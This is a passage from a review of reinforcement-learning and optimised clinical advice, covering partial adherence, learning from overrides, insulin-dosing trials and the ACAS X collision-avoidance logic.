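3. If the doctor starts the new treatment and then reverts to habit, the patient ends up in a bad state, worth −1 in every later period.

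With a discount factor of 0.5, usual practice is worth 0.5 and the full plan is worth 0.55. If the doctor follows each recommendation with probability θ, the result is worth

0.5 + θ × (θ − 0.95)

At 80% adherence the result is 0.38, well below usual practice. The advice does harm whenever adherence is below 95%, and the result is worst, at about 0.27, when doctors follow a little under half of the recommendations. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in most sepsis studies, the same formula gives a threshold of 99.95%. The example is extreme because the bad state is permanent and the possible benefit is tiny, but it shows how a policy that is optimal when always followed can be worse than no advice when doctors follow it only some of the time.

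To find better advice, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet build the possibility of refusal into the values:

value of s = the largest, over all actions a, of θ · Q(s,a) + (1 − θ) · Q(s, usual practice)

The Q values in this formula already account for refusals at later decisions. Ordinary methods can solve the formula because it describes a standard problem in which every action has a chance of being replaced by the usual one.

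As θ falls, the best advice changes only at certain thresholds. Above the highest threshold, the ideal policy is still the best advice. When θ is close to zero, the best advice is the action with the highest value if doctors carry on as usual afterwards, which is a single round of the improvement step in the first section. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that advice chosen this way never does worse than usual practice, and that its results never get worse as adherence rises. A developer who knows only a range for θ can plan for the lowest value in it, which gives the best guaranteed result.

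The thresholds depend on what doctors do when they refuse advice. In one simulation, a patient moves between five levels of illness and may die. The doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose, and higher doses score fewer points because they are more invasive. The ideal policy gives a low dose at the two mildest levels and a high dose at the other three.

| Usual practice | Adherence above which the ideal policy is the best advice | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
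|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 82% | 6.52% |
| Always a medium dose | 51% | 0.97% |
| Always a high dose | 20% | Close to 0% |

A developer who ignores adherence therefore risks little if usual practice is a safe fallback. These results also assume accurate values. If a program overestimates survival with an unusual treatment, adjusting for adherence won't correct the error, and the guarantee no longer holds.

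A warehouse study provides some evidence that adjusting advice can help. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the study, by Sun and colleagues (2022), at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where a program recommended a box size for each order. The program did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. The researchers changed the recommendations that workers were more likely than not to overrule. Refusals fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Because the refusals were partly justified, some of the improvement may have come from better advice rather than from allowing for human stubbornness.

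### When doctors follow half of a plan

Treatments can also depend on each other within a single recommendation. In this invented case, the policy recommends restricting fluid and starting a vasopressor early:

| Fluid | Early vasopressor | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount (usual practice) | No | 80% |
| Restricted (full recommendation) | Yes | 85% |
| Restricted | No | 70% |
| Usual amount | Yes | 81% |

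Patients do worse when a doctor restricts fluid but leaves out the vasopressor than under either the full recommendation or usual care. Suppose survival is 85% with the full recommendation, 70% with fluid restriction alone and 80% with usual care. If 40% of doctors follow the whole recommendation, 30% only restrict fluid and 30% do as usual, overall survival is 0.4 × 85 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 = 79%, a point lower than without any advice. The recommendation does harm overall if the doctors who only restrict fluid are more than half as numerous as those who follow it completely. The clinicians who negotiated with the AI Clinician's advice showed that such behaviour is common enough to matter.

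In this case, the program can instead recommend the vasopressor first and suggest restricting fluid only once the drug is running. If 40% of doctors still complete the plan and 30% stop after the first part, survival is 0.4 × 85 + 0.3 × 81 + 0.3 × 80 = 82.3%. The intended treatment is the same, but stopping halfway no longer harms the patient. To plan this way, a developer must record how doctors respond to each part of the advice and estimate survival for each partial treatment, including combinations that are rare in the records.

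### Offering several good actions

Another design shows the doctor every action that is nearly as good as the best one. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) developed such a method for sepsis in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They reasoned that the reward usually counts only survival, so a doctor may have good reasons, such as side effects or the patient's wishes, to prefer one treatment over another with similar survival.

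Offering several options might also gain more than making a single recommendation. In the opening example, suppose the program offers both changes, and 20% of doctors choose the large one, 60% choose the small one and 20% refuse both. The gain is 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 points, more than either change achieves alone. If half of the doctors who would have made the large change choose the small one instead, the gain is still 1.9 points.

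Tang and colleagues set a margin ζ, the fraction of the best possible value that they are willing to give up. With ζ = 0.05 and a best survival rate of 85%, the cut-off is 0.95 × 85% = 80.75%, so the program offers the treatments with 82% and 85% survival. With ζ = 0.06, the cut-off falls to 79.9% and the program also offers usual practice, so a doctor could follow the advice every time without changing how they treat patients.

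With a series of decisions, small concessions add up. If a doctor gives up 5% of the remaining value at each of 18 decisions, only 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, is left at the end. The method therefore calculates values on the assumption that the doctor will always choose the worst action on the list:

1. Use ordinary Q-learning to estimate V*(s), the best value obtainable from each state.
2. Start a second table of values, Q(s,a), at zero.
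3. Take a record containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state s′.
4. List the actions in s′ whose current Q is at least (1 − ζ) × V*(s′).
5. Move Q(s,a) a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the worst action on that list. If the list is empty, use the best action in s′ instead.
6. Repeat with other records until the values settle. The final list for each state is the advice.

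Tang and colleagues prove that this method works if rewards are never negative and a patient can never return to an earlier state. Neither condition holds in their sepsis problem, where death has a reward of −100 and patients can recover and then get worse again. Adding time to the state would prevent returns but leave fewer records for each state. In simple test problems that allowed returns, the method usually converged when ζ was small and the discount factor was not too close to 1.

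They applied it to 20,940 patients from MIMIC-III. On the advice of an intensive care doctor, they replaced the AI Clinician's fluid levels with more practical ones, such as 500 millilitres to 1 litre. They also left out treatments with fewer than five records in a given state. With ζ = 0.05, half the states had more than one recommended action, and patients in better condition had more options on average. The sets scored 84.3 and 89.7 on two doubly robust estimators, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the single best actions and 73.1 for the clinicians. These estimates have the weaknesses described earlier, so the advantage over clinicians is unproven.

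Strangely, in certain states the method rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be so ill that the choice hardly matters. The rating could also result from the same error that led other sepsis policies to undertreat the sickest patients. A doctor who is offered both "maximum treatment" and "no treatment" may well stop trusting the program.

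Tang and colleagues did not test the sets on clinicians. Showing lists of treatments to the 228 critical care physicians brought no clear improvement, but those lists came from a different model.

### Letting the operator set one parameter

A designer can also let operators adjust one part of the advice and have the algorithm optimise the rest. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could slightly modify its output.

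In air traffic control, the program could let controllers set the separation distance. Controllers in MAHALO often altered advice that left a wider gap than they liked. In the earlier invented example, two aircraft are 45 miles from the point where their courses cross at 68 degrees. Setting the distance to 6 miles would produce a turn of about 14 degrees, 8 miles a turn of about 18 degrees, and 10 miles a turn of about 23 degrees. The program would still choose which aircraft to turn and in which direction, and it could reject any setting below the legal minimum of 5 miles. MAHALO did not test this design, so it is unknown whether controllers would accept more advice.

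The frequency of advice could also be adjustable. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, tested this in a simplified air traffic control task, though the researchers chose the setting. Their system counts the pairs of aircraft on course to come too close within the next few minutes. If a controller's instruction increases that count by more than the best of four computed alternatives would, the system records a "self-complicating" decision. After a certain number of these decisions, it starts giving advisories, which the controller has 15 seconds to accept or reject.

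This support made traffic safer and more efficient than manual control. But when the threshold was lower and advisories came more often, participants were more frustrated and less accepting, and their workload ratings did not improve. Controllers who could choose the threshold might therefore turn down help that makes traffic safer. Separation is a better parameter for controllers to set, since any value above the minimum is safe and the controller mainly trades extra distance for a smaller risk. IJtsma and colleagues instead suggest a display that helps controllers combine information and leaves the decision entirely to them.

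### Learning from refusals

Refusals could also be used to improve the advice. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work at the company Altitude, propose this for long-term conditions such as heart failure. They cite a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, and argue that developers should treat these decisions as data. A modified recommendation is particularly useful because it shows that the advice was roughly right and which way to change it.

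The same refusal can have quite different causes, and each calls for a different correction:

| Reason for the override | What the system should update |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something missing from the record | The information included in the state |
| The clinician has the same information but disagrees | The estimated value of the treatments |
| There is too little time or staff | Nothing |
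| A local protocol requires something else | The description of the organisation's rules |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to do it | The estimate of that clinician's capability |

Clinicians don't usually record the reason, so the system has to infer it. Singh and colleagues use a formula like those that train language models on human preferences. If R is the estimated value of a treatment, the probability that a clinician prefers their own treatment a′ to the recommended treatment r is

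σ(β · [R(a′) − R(r)]), where β = β₀ + β₁ · κ

The function σ turns any number into a probability. κ is the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1, so responses from more capable clinicians count for more. The system first holds the treatment values fixed and rates each clinician by how well those values predict the clinician's decisions. It then holds the ratings fixed, updates the values, and repeats both steps.

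The weighting is meant to prevent what they call suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start a recommended heart failure drug because they have little experience with it. If all responses count equally, the system learns that the drug is a poor choice and stops recommending it. Suppose κ is 0.2 for those 35 and 0.9 for the 15 who accept. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the refusals have a total weight of 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 and the acceptances 15 × 1.0 = 15, so the system keeps recommending the drug. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, the weights are 38.5 and about 21.8, and it stops. Whether the weighting prevents the bias therefore depends on the choice of β₀ and β₁.

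A deeper problem is that the system rates clinicians as highly capable when they behave as its current values predict, so an expert who correctly disagrees with those values may get a low rating. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular and propose checking the learned values against patients' later outcomes, but that check is open to the same confounding as the sepsis records.

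Singh and colleagues also describe other ways the system could learn people's mistakes. If the most capable clinicians share a bad habit, giving those clinicians more weight makes the system adopt it faster. Someone who accepts 95% of the advice without much thought will look like a strong supporter of it. And once the system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or refuse it, so the system receives no further evidence that dropping it was wrong. Meanwhile the override rate falls, which looks like success. They recommend auditing the advice the system has stopped giving and occasionally presenting it again in test cases.

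They have not yet reported results. Their formula also lets the value of a treatment depend on how the organisation is paid, so the system could learn what benefits the organisation financially as well as what helps the patient. Evidence from retail suggests that the value of an override varies widely. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time and lowered profitability by 5.77% on average. Overriding the tool raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, where it had little history to learn from.

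### Short tips over repeated rounds

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) tested the effect of giving people a single sentence of advice. Online participants managed a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to three workers who were good at different things. Participants aimed to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible, and often had to choose between giving a worker an unsuitable task and leaving the worker idle.

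The program chose its tip in three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning produced Q*(s,a), the value of taking action a and then playing perfectly.
2. The program considered many rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". It applied each rule to recorded human games and changed only the decisions that the rule covered.
3. It added up Q* over all the resulting decisions and chose the rule with the highest total.

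A rule therefore scores well if it corrects mistakes that matter, even rare ones. The calculation assumes that people follow the tip completely and that the tip does not greatly change which situations arise.

In the harder version of the game, 1,011 participants played two rounds with all three workers and then four rounds without the chef. For those four rounds, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of three tips or no tip.

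| Tip | Source | Compliance | Played perfectly in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Server should cook twice" | Learned | Low at first, more than doubled over four rounds | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" | Most popular among earlier players | Higher than for the learned tip | Under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Most frequent difference from perfect play | Relatively low | Under 1% |
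| None | – | – | Under 1% |

The learned tip looked wrong because the server cooks slowly, and participants had just learned never to give the server any cooking. Several said afterwards that they ignored the tip at first and then found that it worked. The learned-tip group averaged 37.1 steps in the last round, significantly fewer than any other group, where a perfect score was 34. Participants without a tip took four rounds to match the learned-tip group's first-round performance.

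The popular tip recommended a smaller change and more people followed it, but participants who got no tip did the same thing about as often, so the high compliance rate was a poor measure of the tip's effect. The third tip described part of perfect play but made results worse, probably because it directed attention to a late and unimportant step. Participants who got the learned tip also discovered other parts of the best strategy on their own.

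In an easier version with 1,317 participants and all three workers throughout, the learned tip helped less. In the last round, 35% of participants who received it played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

Each round of the kitchen experiment took the same form and gave a clear score, so participants could try the tip and see whether it helped. The researchers could also calculate perfect play exactly. In sepsis, clinicians cannot test advice this way, and researchers cannot calculate the best treatment exactly.

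### Advice withheld because people would refuse it

The growth in compliance is a problem for any system that treats adherence as fixed. In the earlier choice between a small change worth 2 points and a large one worth 5, the small change is the better recommendation if adherence to the large one stays at 20%. But if that adherence rises from 20% to 30%, 40% and 50% over four equal periods, the large change gains 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 points, or 7.0 in total, compared with 6.4 for the small one. A system that measured adherence in the first period and then switched to the small change would never observe this increase.

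Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that adherence may change as people gain or lose trust, and suggest estimating it continually from past decisions. They also point out that when a recommendation matches what the doctor would have done anyway, their agreement doesn't show whether the doctor is willing to follow advice. The closer a system keeps to usual practice, the less it can learn about whether doctors would now accept bolder advice.

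Doctors may not learn much from their own experience either. In a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe, people find out whether the program was right only if they choose to act. A doctor who decides against a biopsy, for example, gets no result to compare with the program's advice. Even a rational person can then fail to learn how accurate the program is and keep overruling it some of the time.

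Adapting recommendations to what doctors will accept is also objectionable in principle, because it can mislead them. A doctor will naturally assume that a recommendation is the program's best estimate of what the patient needs. That assumption is false if the program recommends a weaker treatment because the doctor would probably refuse a better one. If the program adjusts to each doctor separately, two patients in the same condition may also receive different recommendations because one has a more sceptical doctor. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method chooses advice for its expected results rather than its likelihood of being accepted, but it can still withhold the treatment with the highest estimated value. The program could avoid misleading doctors by showing that treatment together with the alternative it recommends if the doctor declines.

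Better evidence could also raise adherence, since some clinicians wanted a published trial before they would trust the AI Clinician. If a successful trial raised adherence to the large change from 20% to 60%, recommending that change would gain 3.0 points, nearly twice the gain from recommending the small one. But a hospital has little reason to run that trial if the treatment no longer appears in its system's advice.

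## What happened when learned or optimised advice was tested in use?

In a prospective test, people receive the advice and researchers observe the outcome rather than estimating it from past records. Much of the prospective evidence on learned advice comes from insulin dosing, where blood sugar responds within hours and a sensor can measure it continuously.

### Reinforcement learning for insulin doses

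Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low, so doctors adjust the dose in steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a program to recommend these adjustments, using the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. It learns in three ways:

1. A patient model learns to predict blood sugar at seven points in the day from the patient's history and insulin doses.
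2. A policy practises on this model and earns rewards for good control of blood sugar.
3. The policy also learns to reproduce the doses that doctors gave, which keeps its recommendations within a reasonable range.

The system therefore combines reinforcement learning with imitation. The imitation is probably needed because the patient model is a rough simulator. Its predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L).

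Wang and colleagues' insulin-dosing policy stayed close to doctors' practice, differing from their doses by an average of 1.10 units in one set of test patients and 1.20 in another. They present these small differences as evidence of accuracy, but a program that copied the doctors exactly would show no difference at all, so the measure can't show an improvement on them. When they compared doses with those chosen by a panel of experts, the policy was off by 1.18 units on average, junior doctors by 1.46 and senior doctors by 0.95. If the panel was right, following the advice would improve junior doctors' dosing but might make senior doctors' dosing worse.

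Endocrinologists then reviewed the system's recommendations for 20 patients at the bedside. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5% of the recommendations, a higher share than the first time. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust.

In the feasibility trial, the system advised on 16 patients for five days. Doctors could refuse its advice but adopted 90.2% of it. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L on the first day to 8.6 on the last, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia (blood sugar low enough to need treatment by staff).

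This trial had no comparison group, and the patients' blood sugar would probably have improved under ordinary care too, since they had entered hospital to get it under control. The trial is some evidence that the system is safe in the short term in a closely supervised ward, but 16 patients are too few to rule out uncommon harm.

In type 1 diabetes, patients usually choose their own mealtime doses, so they are the ones who can refuse advice. *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) tested a system for two situations where standard doses often fail. High-fat meals require more insulin and meals before exercise require less, but the right adjustment varies from person to person. The problem suits reinforcement learning because the same person faces similar meals repeatedly and can see the result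 of each dose the same day. The registry entry, McGill University's *A Learning Algorithm for MDI Individuals With Type 1 Diabetes*, lists 15 participants. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from June 2026, still classes such systems as emerging research tools.

### Randomised trials of insulin advice

Most of the randomised evidence concerns programs that do not use reinforcement learning. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven. They do not describe any of the systems tested as reinforcement learning.

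The trial closest to Wang and colleagues' work came from some of the same researchers. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin dosing guided either by a program or by senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience. Ying and colleagues describe the program as machine learning on health records, so its results can't be credited to reinforcement learning. Each morning, doctors reviewed the program's doses for the next 24 hours and could change them. They adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%).

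Over five days, patients in the program's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. After adjustment, the program's advantage was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The trial tested whether the program was non-inferior, which the researchers had defined in advance as no more than 6 points worse. The program met this standard because the lower end of the interval was −2.7. The interval also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the program was better. If the true advantage is 2.7 points, a trial would need roughly 1,200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it.

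The adoption rate may have been very high because the doctors trusted the program, or because its doses were so close to their own that they had little to object to. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the endocrinologists in the comparison group treated different patients. Total insulin doses were similar in the two groups once the researchers adjusted for baseline differences, which suggests that the program treated patients about as aggressively as the doctors did.

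An earlier trial by Nimri and colleagues (2020) also tested non-inferiority, in patients with type 1 diabetes. According to *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, patients spent 50.2% of the time in the target range when a program adjusted their insulin and 51.6% when physicians did.

In two of the trials that Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed, ABC4D and PEPPER, people with type 1 diabetes used a calculator that adapted its mealtime advice to the results of similar past meals. For comparison, each participant also used an ordinary calculator for a separate period. The table lists these trials alongside the two hospital studies.

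| System | Source of the advice | Compared with | Advice followed | Time in target range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and imitation | No comparison group | 90.2% | Rose from 61.4% to 85.5% |
| Ying and colleagues | Machine learning on hospital records | Senior endocrinologists | 98.9% | 76.4%, against 73.6% |
| ABC4D | Similar past meals | Non-adaptive calculator | 78.7%, against 93.5% | Changed by +0.1 points, against +1.9 |
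| PEPPER | Similar past meals, with safety alerts | Standard calculator | 87% | 62.5%, against 58.4% |

In ABC4D, people accepted the adaptive advice less often than the ordinary calculator's and reduced its recommended doses by more. The difference in acceptance, about 15 percentage points, is close to the 18 points by which controllers in MUFASA preferred their own solutions to a colleague's. But the patients in ABC4D may have had good reason to refuse, since the adaptive doses brought no measurable benefit. The analysis included only 33 people. PEPPER ended early, and its 4-point advantage could be due to chance.

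The clearest improvement in the review came from a program that barely deviated from accepted practice. Nayak and colleagues gave people with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that asked for their morning blood sugar and adjusted their insulin by rules taken from guidelines and approved by clinicians. Within eight weeks, 81.3% of them reached good blood sugar control, compared with 25.0% of those under ordinary care. The assistant adjusted the dose 7.3 times on average, while clinicians adjusted it 1.6 times. Patients using the assistant also took their insulin more reliably. The trial was small, but the size of the difference suggests that many patients in ordinary care did worse because nobody adjusted their dose often enough, rather than because the guidelines were wrong.

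A 2026 trial at the University of Virginia supports the same conclusion. Its algorithm used readings from a continuous glucose sensor to guide weekly changes in insulin over 16 weeks. HospiMedica's *CGM-Based Algorithm Enhances Insulin Dose Adjustment in Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) reports that patients using it spent more time at safe blood sugar levels than those who adjusted their own doses. It isn't clear that the algorithm learned from data. In University of Virginia School of Medicine's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026), one of the researchers describes adding newer data-driven methods as future work.

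Judging learned advice requires knowing whom it was compared with. A program that does better than patients adjusting their own insulin may only be applying the usual rules more consistently. To do better than senior endocrinologists, it would have to use something they don't know, and none of the insulin trials described here has shown a program doing better than them.

### Collision avoidance with a known model

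Large aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and issues an advisory to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on collision avoidance leaves responsibility and authority for the flight with the crew, so pilots can refuse an advisory.

Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand over many years. In a report on how to replace them, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2010) complained of "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". Its replacement, ACAS X, calculates when to alert and what to advise. ACAS X deviates from those inherited rules much as the AI Clinician deviates from doctors' habits, but it doesn't learn from records of past decisions. Engineers write down a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, then use dynamic programming to find the best policy for that model:

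1. The state describes the relative positions and speeds of the aircraft and any advisory already in force.
2. The model gives the probability of each possible next state, P(s′|s,a), for every action.
3. A cost function puts a price on a collision and smaller prices on disturbances such as alerting the crew.
4. The program starts at the point where the aircraft would be closest and works backwards, calculating the total cost of each action in each state.

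In symbols, the cost of action a in state s is

J(s,a) = c(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) · [lowest J(s′,a′)]

This has the same form as the formula for Q in the first section, with costs in place of rewards. But here engineers supply the probabilities directly, so the program can calculate the result of an action that no pilot has ever taken, though the accuracy of that result still depends on the accuracy of the model.

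In an invented example, the system assigns a penalty of 1 to a collision and 0.01 to an alert, then chooses the action with the lower expected penalty. At first, the chance of a collision is 0.5% if the system stays silent and 0.1% if it advises a climb. The expected penalty is 0.005 for silence and 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 for the alert, so the system stays silent. A few seconds later, the chances are 4% and 0.3%. The expected penalty is now 0.04 for silence and 0.013 for the alert, so the system tells the pilot to climb. The full calculation also includes the option of waiting, because a few more seconds may show that the other aircraft is about to level off.

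Pilots don't always respond to advisories, and *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* lists this among the uncertainties in its model. If pilots follow 80% of advisories, the advice to climb lowers the risk from 4% to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.04%, instead of to 0.3%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use the same mixture of advice and usual behaviour. Unlike the AI Clinician, ACAS X accounts for imperfect adherence from the start.

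### Setting the cost of an alert

Deciding how heavily to penalise an alert is harder than running the calculation. A member of the programme told the Flight Safety Foundation that a system could be perfectly safe if it alerted pilots constantly, but that it also has to suit normal operations. The FAA's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (2014) reports that monitoring of flights showed TCAS worked as intended but gave alerts in many normal, safe situations.

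Aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways fly close together on purpose, which can trigger TCAS alerts even when there is no danger. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that TCAS alerts so often on some of these approaches that pilots frequently switch off its advice on what to do. They then lose that protection in the rare case where the other aircraft drifts across.

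In the invented example, raising the penalty for an alert from 0.01 to 0.02 would remove alerts that lower the risk of collision by only one or two percentage points. On its own, this change makes flying less safe. But if pilots who received fewer needless alerts followed 95% of the remaining advisories instead of 80%, the risk after an advisory to climb would fall from 1.04% to about 0.49%. A calculation that treats adherence as fixed leaves out this gain, so designers have to look for it separately.

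Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe the aim as advice that is safe, suitable and acceptable. Designers can pursue all three by changing the penalties used in the optimisation, calculating a new policy and simulating it. Expert and operational users help define the objectives. Because there are many settings to try, Smith used surrogate modelling, which predicts each setting's performance with a quick approximation so that only promising ones need a full simulation.

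When pilots find an alert unnecessary, designers can increase the penalty for issuing it and then measure how much the change reduces safety. This is quite different from training a policy to imitate pilots. In sepsis, a developer who made the advice more acceptable to doctors would have no comparable way to measure how many lives were lost as a result.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared the new logic with TCAS in simulations using models of how aircraft encounter each other in American airspace, and found the new logic safer and better performing. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) also presents the approach as a way to increase safety without disturbing normal flights, so the optimised policy should interfere with pilots less than the hand-written rules do in many ordinary encounters. Both assessments come from the laboratory that developed the system, and they depend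 on how well the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

The design has since become an industry standard. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018) covers ACAS Xa, the general version, and ACAS Xo, a version for particular operations such as parallel approaches. The Bulletin's *ACAS X Provides Next-Generation Collision Avoidance* (2023), also from Lincoln Laboratory, claims dramatically fewer nuisance alerts and better safety. It calls the method machine learning, which some readers could wrongly take to mean learning from records.

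Alerts are common enough that the claim about them can be checked fairly quickly with data from airline flights, but collisions are much rarer. If the collision rate with the old system was one in 10 million flights, the new one would need about 30 million flights without a collision before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. The case that ACAS X reduces collisions will therefore rest on simulation for a long time.

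### Sepsis advice has not reached the same stage

The AI Clinician has moved from past records to live hospital data, but not in a randomised trial. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* (2022) is the study's protocol. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists the study as observational, with two sites and an estimated 15 participants.

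Such studies usually come before a trial. *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (Kildal, 2026) describes the "silent" trial, in which a program runs in the background without influencing treatment. A silent trial can reveal missing data, delays and absurd recommendations, but not whether patients would do better if doctors followed the advice. Few clinical programs get past this stage. Kildal cites a count of only 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings worldwide up to 2024.

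The OVISS rule for starting vasopressin, which has only retrospective support, may be the next to be tested in use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* (2025) reports that the researchers plan to use it in real clinical settings and then expand nationally. The announcement mentions no randomised trial, and CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* notes that none has identified the best way to decide when to start the drug. If hospitals adopted the rule and compared patients whose doctors followed it with patients whose doctors didn't, the comparison would be confounded again. Introducing the rule in hospitals in random order would avoid this. A randomised trial of either policy may already be registered, but neither the Imperial study nor the announced plan is one.

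Doctors have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, which was to give less fluid and more vasopressor. The CLOVERS trial, run at 60 American centres, compared a restrictive fluid strategy that relied on earlier vasopressors with a liberal fluid strategy. RT Magazine's *Sepsis Treatment Strategies Comparable* reports no significant difference in deaths within 90 days. CLOVERS gave each group one broad strategy, so it can't refute a policy that chooses doses for individual patients, but it makes a very large benefit from the same general shift less plausible.

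A trial of the AI Clinician itself would need a number of patients that depends on how much benefit one expects. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The developers' estimates imply a fall from about 22% to 8%. A more modest hope is a fall to 20%. The last column assumes that doctors follow half the advice and that refusals halve the benefit.

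| Mortality if doctors always follow the advice | Patients needed | Patients needed if they follow half |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 200 | 960 |
| 20% | 13,000 | 53,000 |

If the original estimate were roughly right, a modest trial would detect the benefit. A benefit of two percentage points would still save many lives, but proving it would take a very large trial, and with low adherence the trial would need to be about four times as large.

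### What makes a deviation testable

Ying and colleagues could plan their insulin trial with only 142 patients because a sensor measured every patient's blood sugar throughout the five days, and because they accepted a 6-point margin instead of trying to prove superiority. Death happens at most once per patient and has many causes besides the dose, so a sepsis trial provides far less information per patient. Doctors can also correct a poor insulin dose after the next reading, whereas a mistake in septic shock may be irreversible.

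ACAS X gets no quick feedback on collisions, so its developers relied on a credible simulator. Wang and colleagues had a weaker simulator, so they kept the doses close to those doctors prescribe and tested them on a supervised ward.

Keeping doses close to practice makes a trial safer but less informative about the effects of deviating. Suppose a program's dose differs substantially from the doctors' for one patient in ten, and would raise those patients' time in the target range by 10 percentage points. The average gain across all patients is then 1 point. Detecting that gain would take roughly 8,700 patients if blood sugar varied as much as it did in Ying and colleagues' trial.

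A better design would ask the doctor for a dose before showing the program's, then randomise only the patients for whom the two differ seriously. About 87 such patients would be enough, and finding them would mean screening 870. The same design could work in sepsis, although it would need many more patients than an insulin trial. Doctors would have to be willing to give either treatment, so the trial could include only deviations they already considered reasonable.
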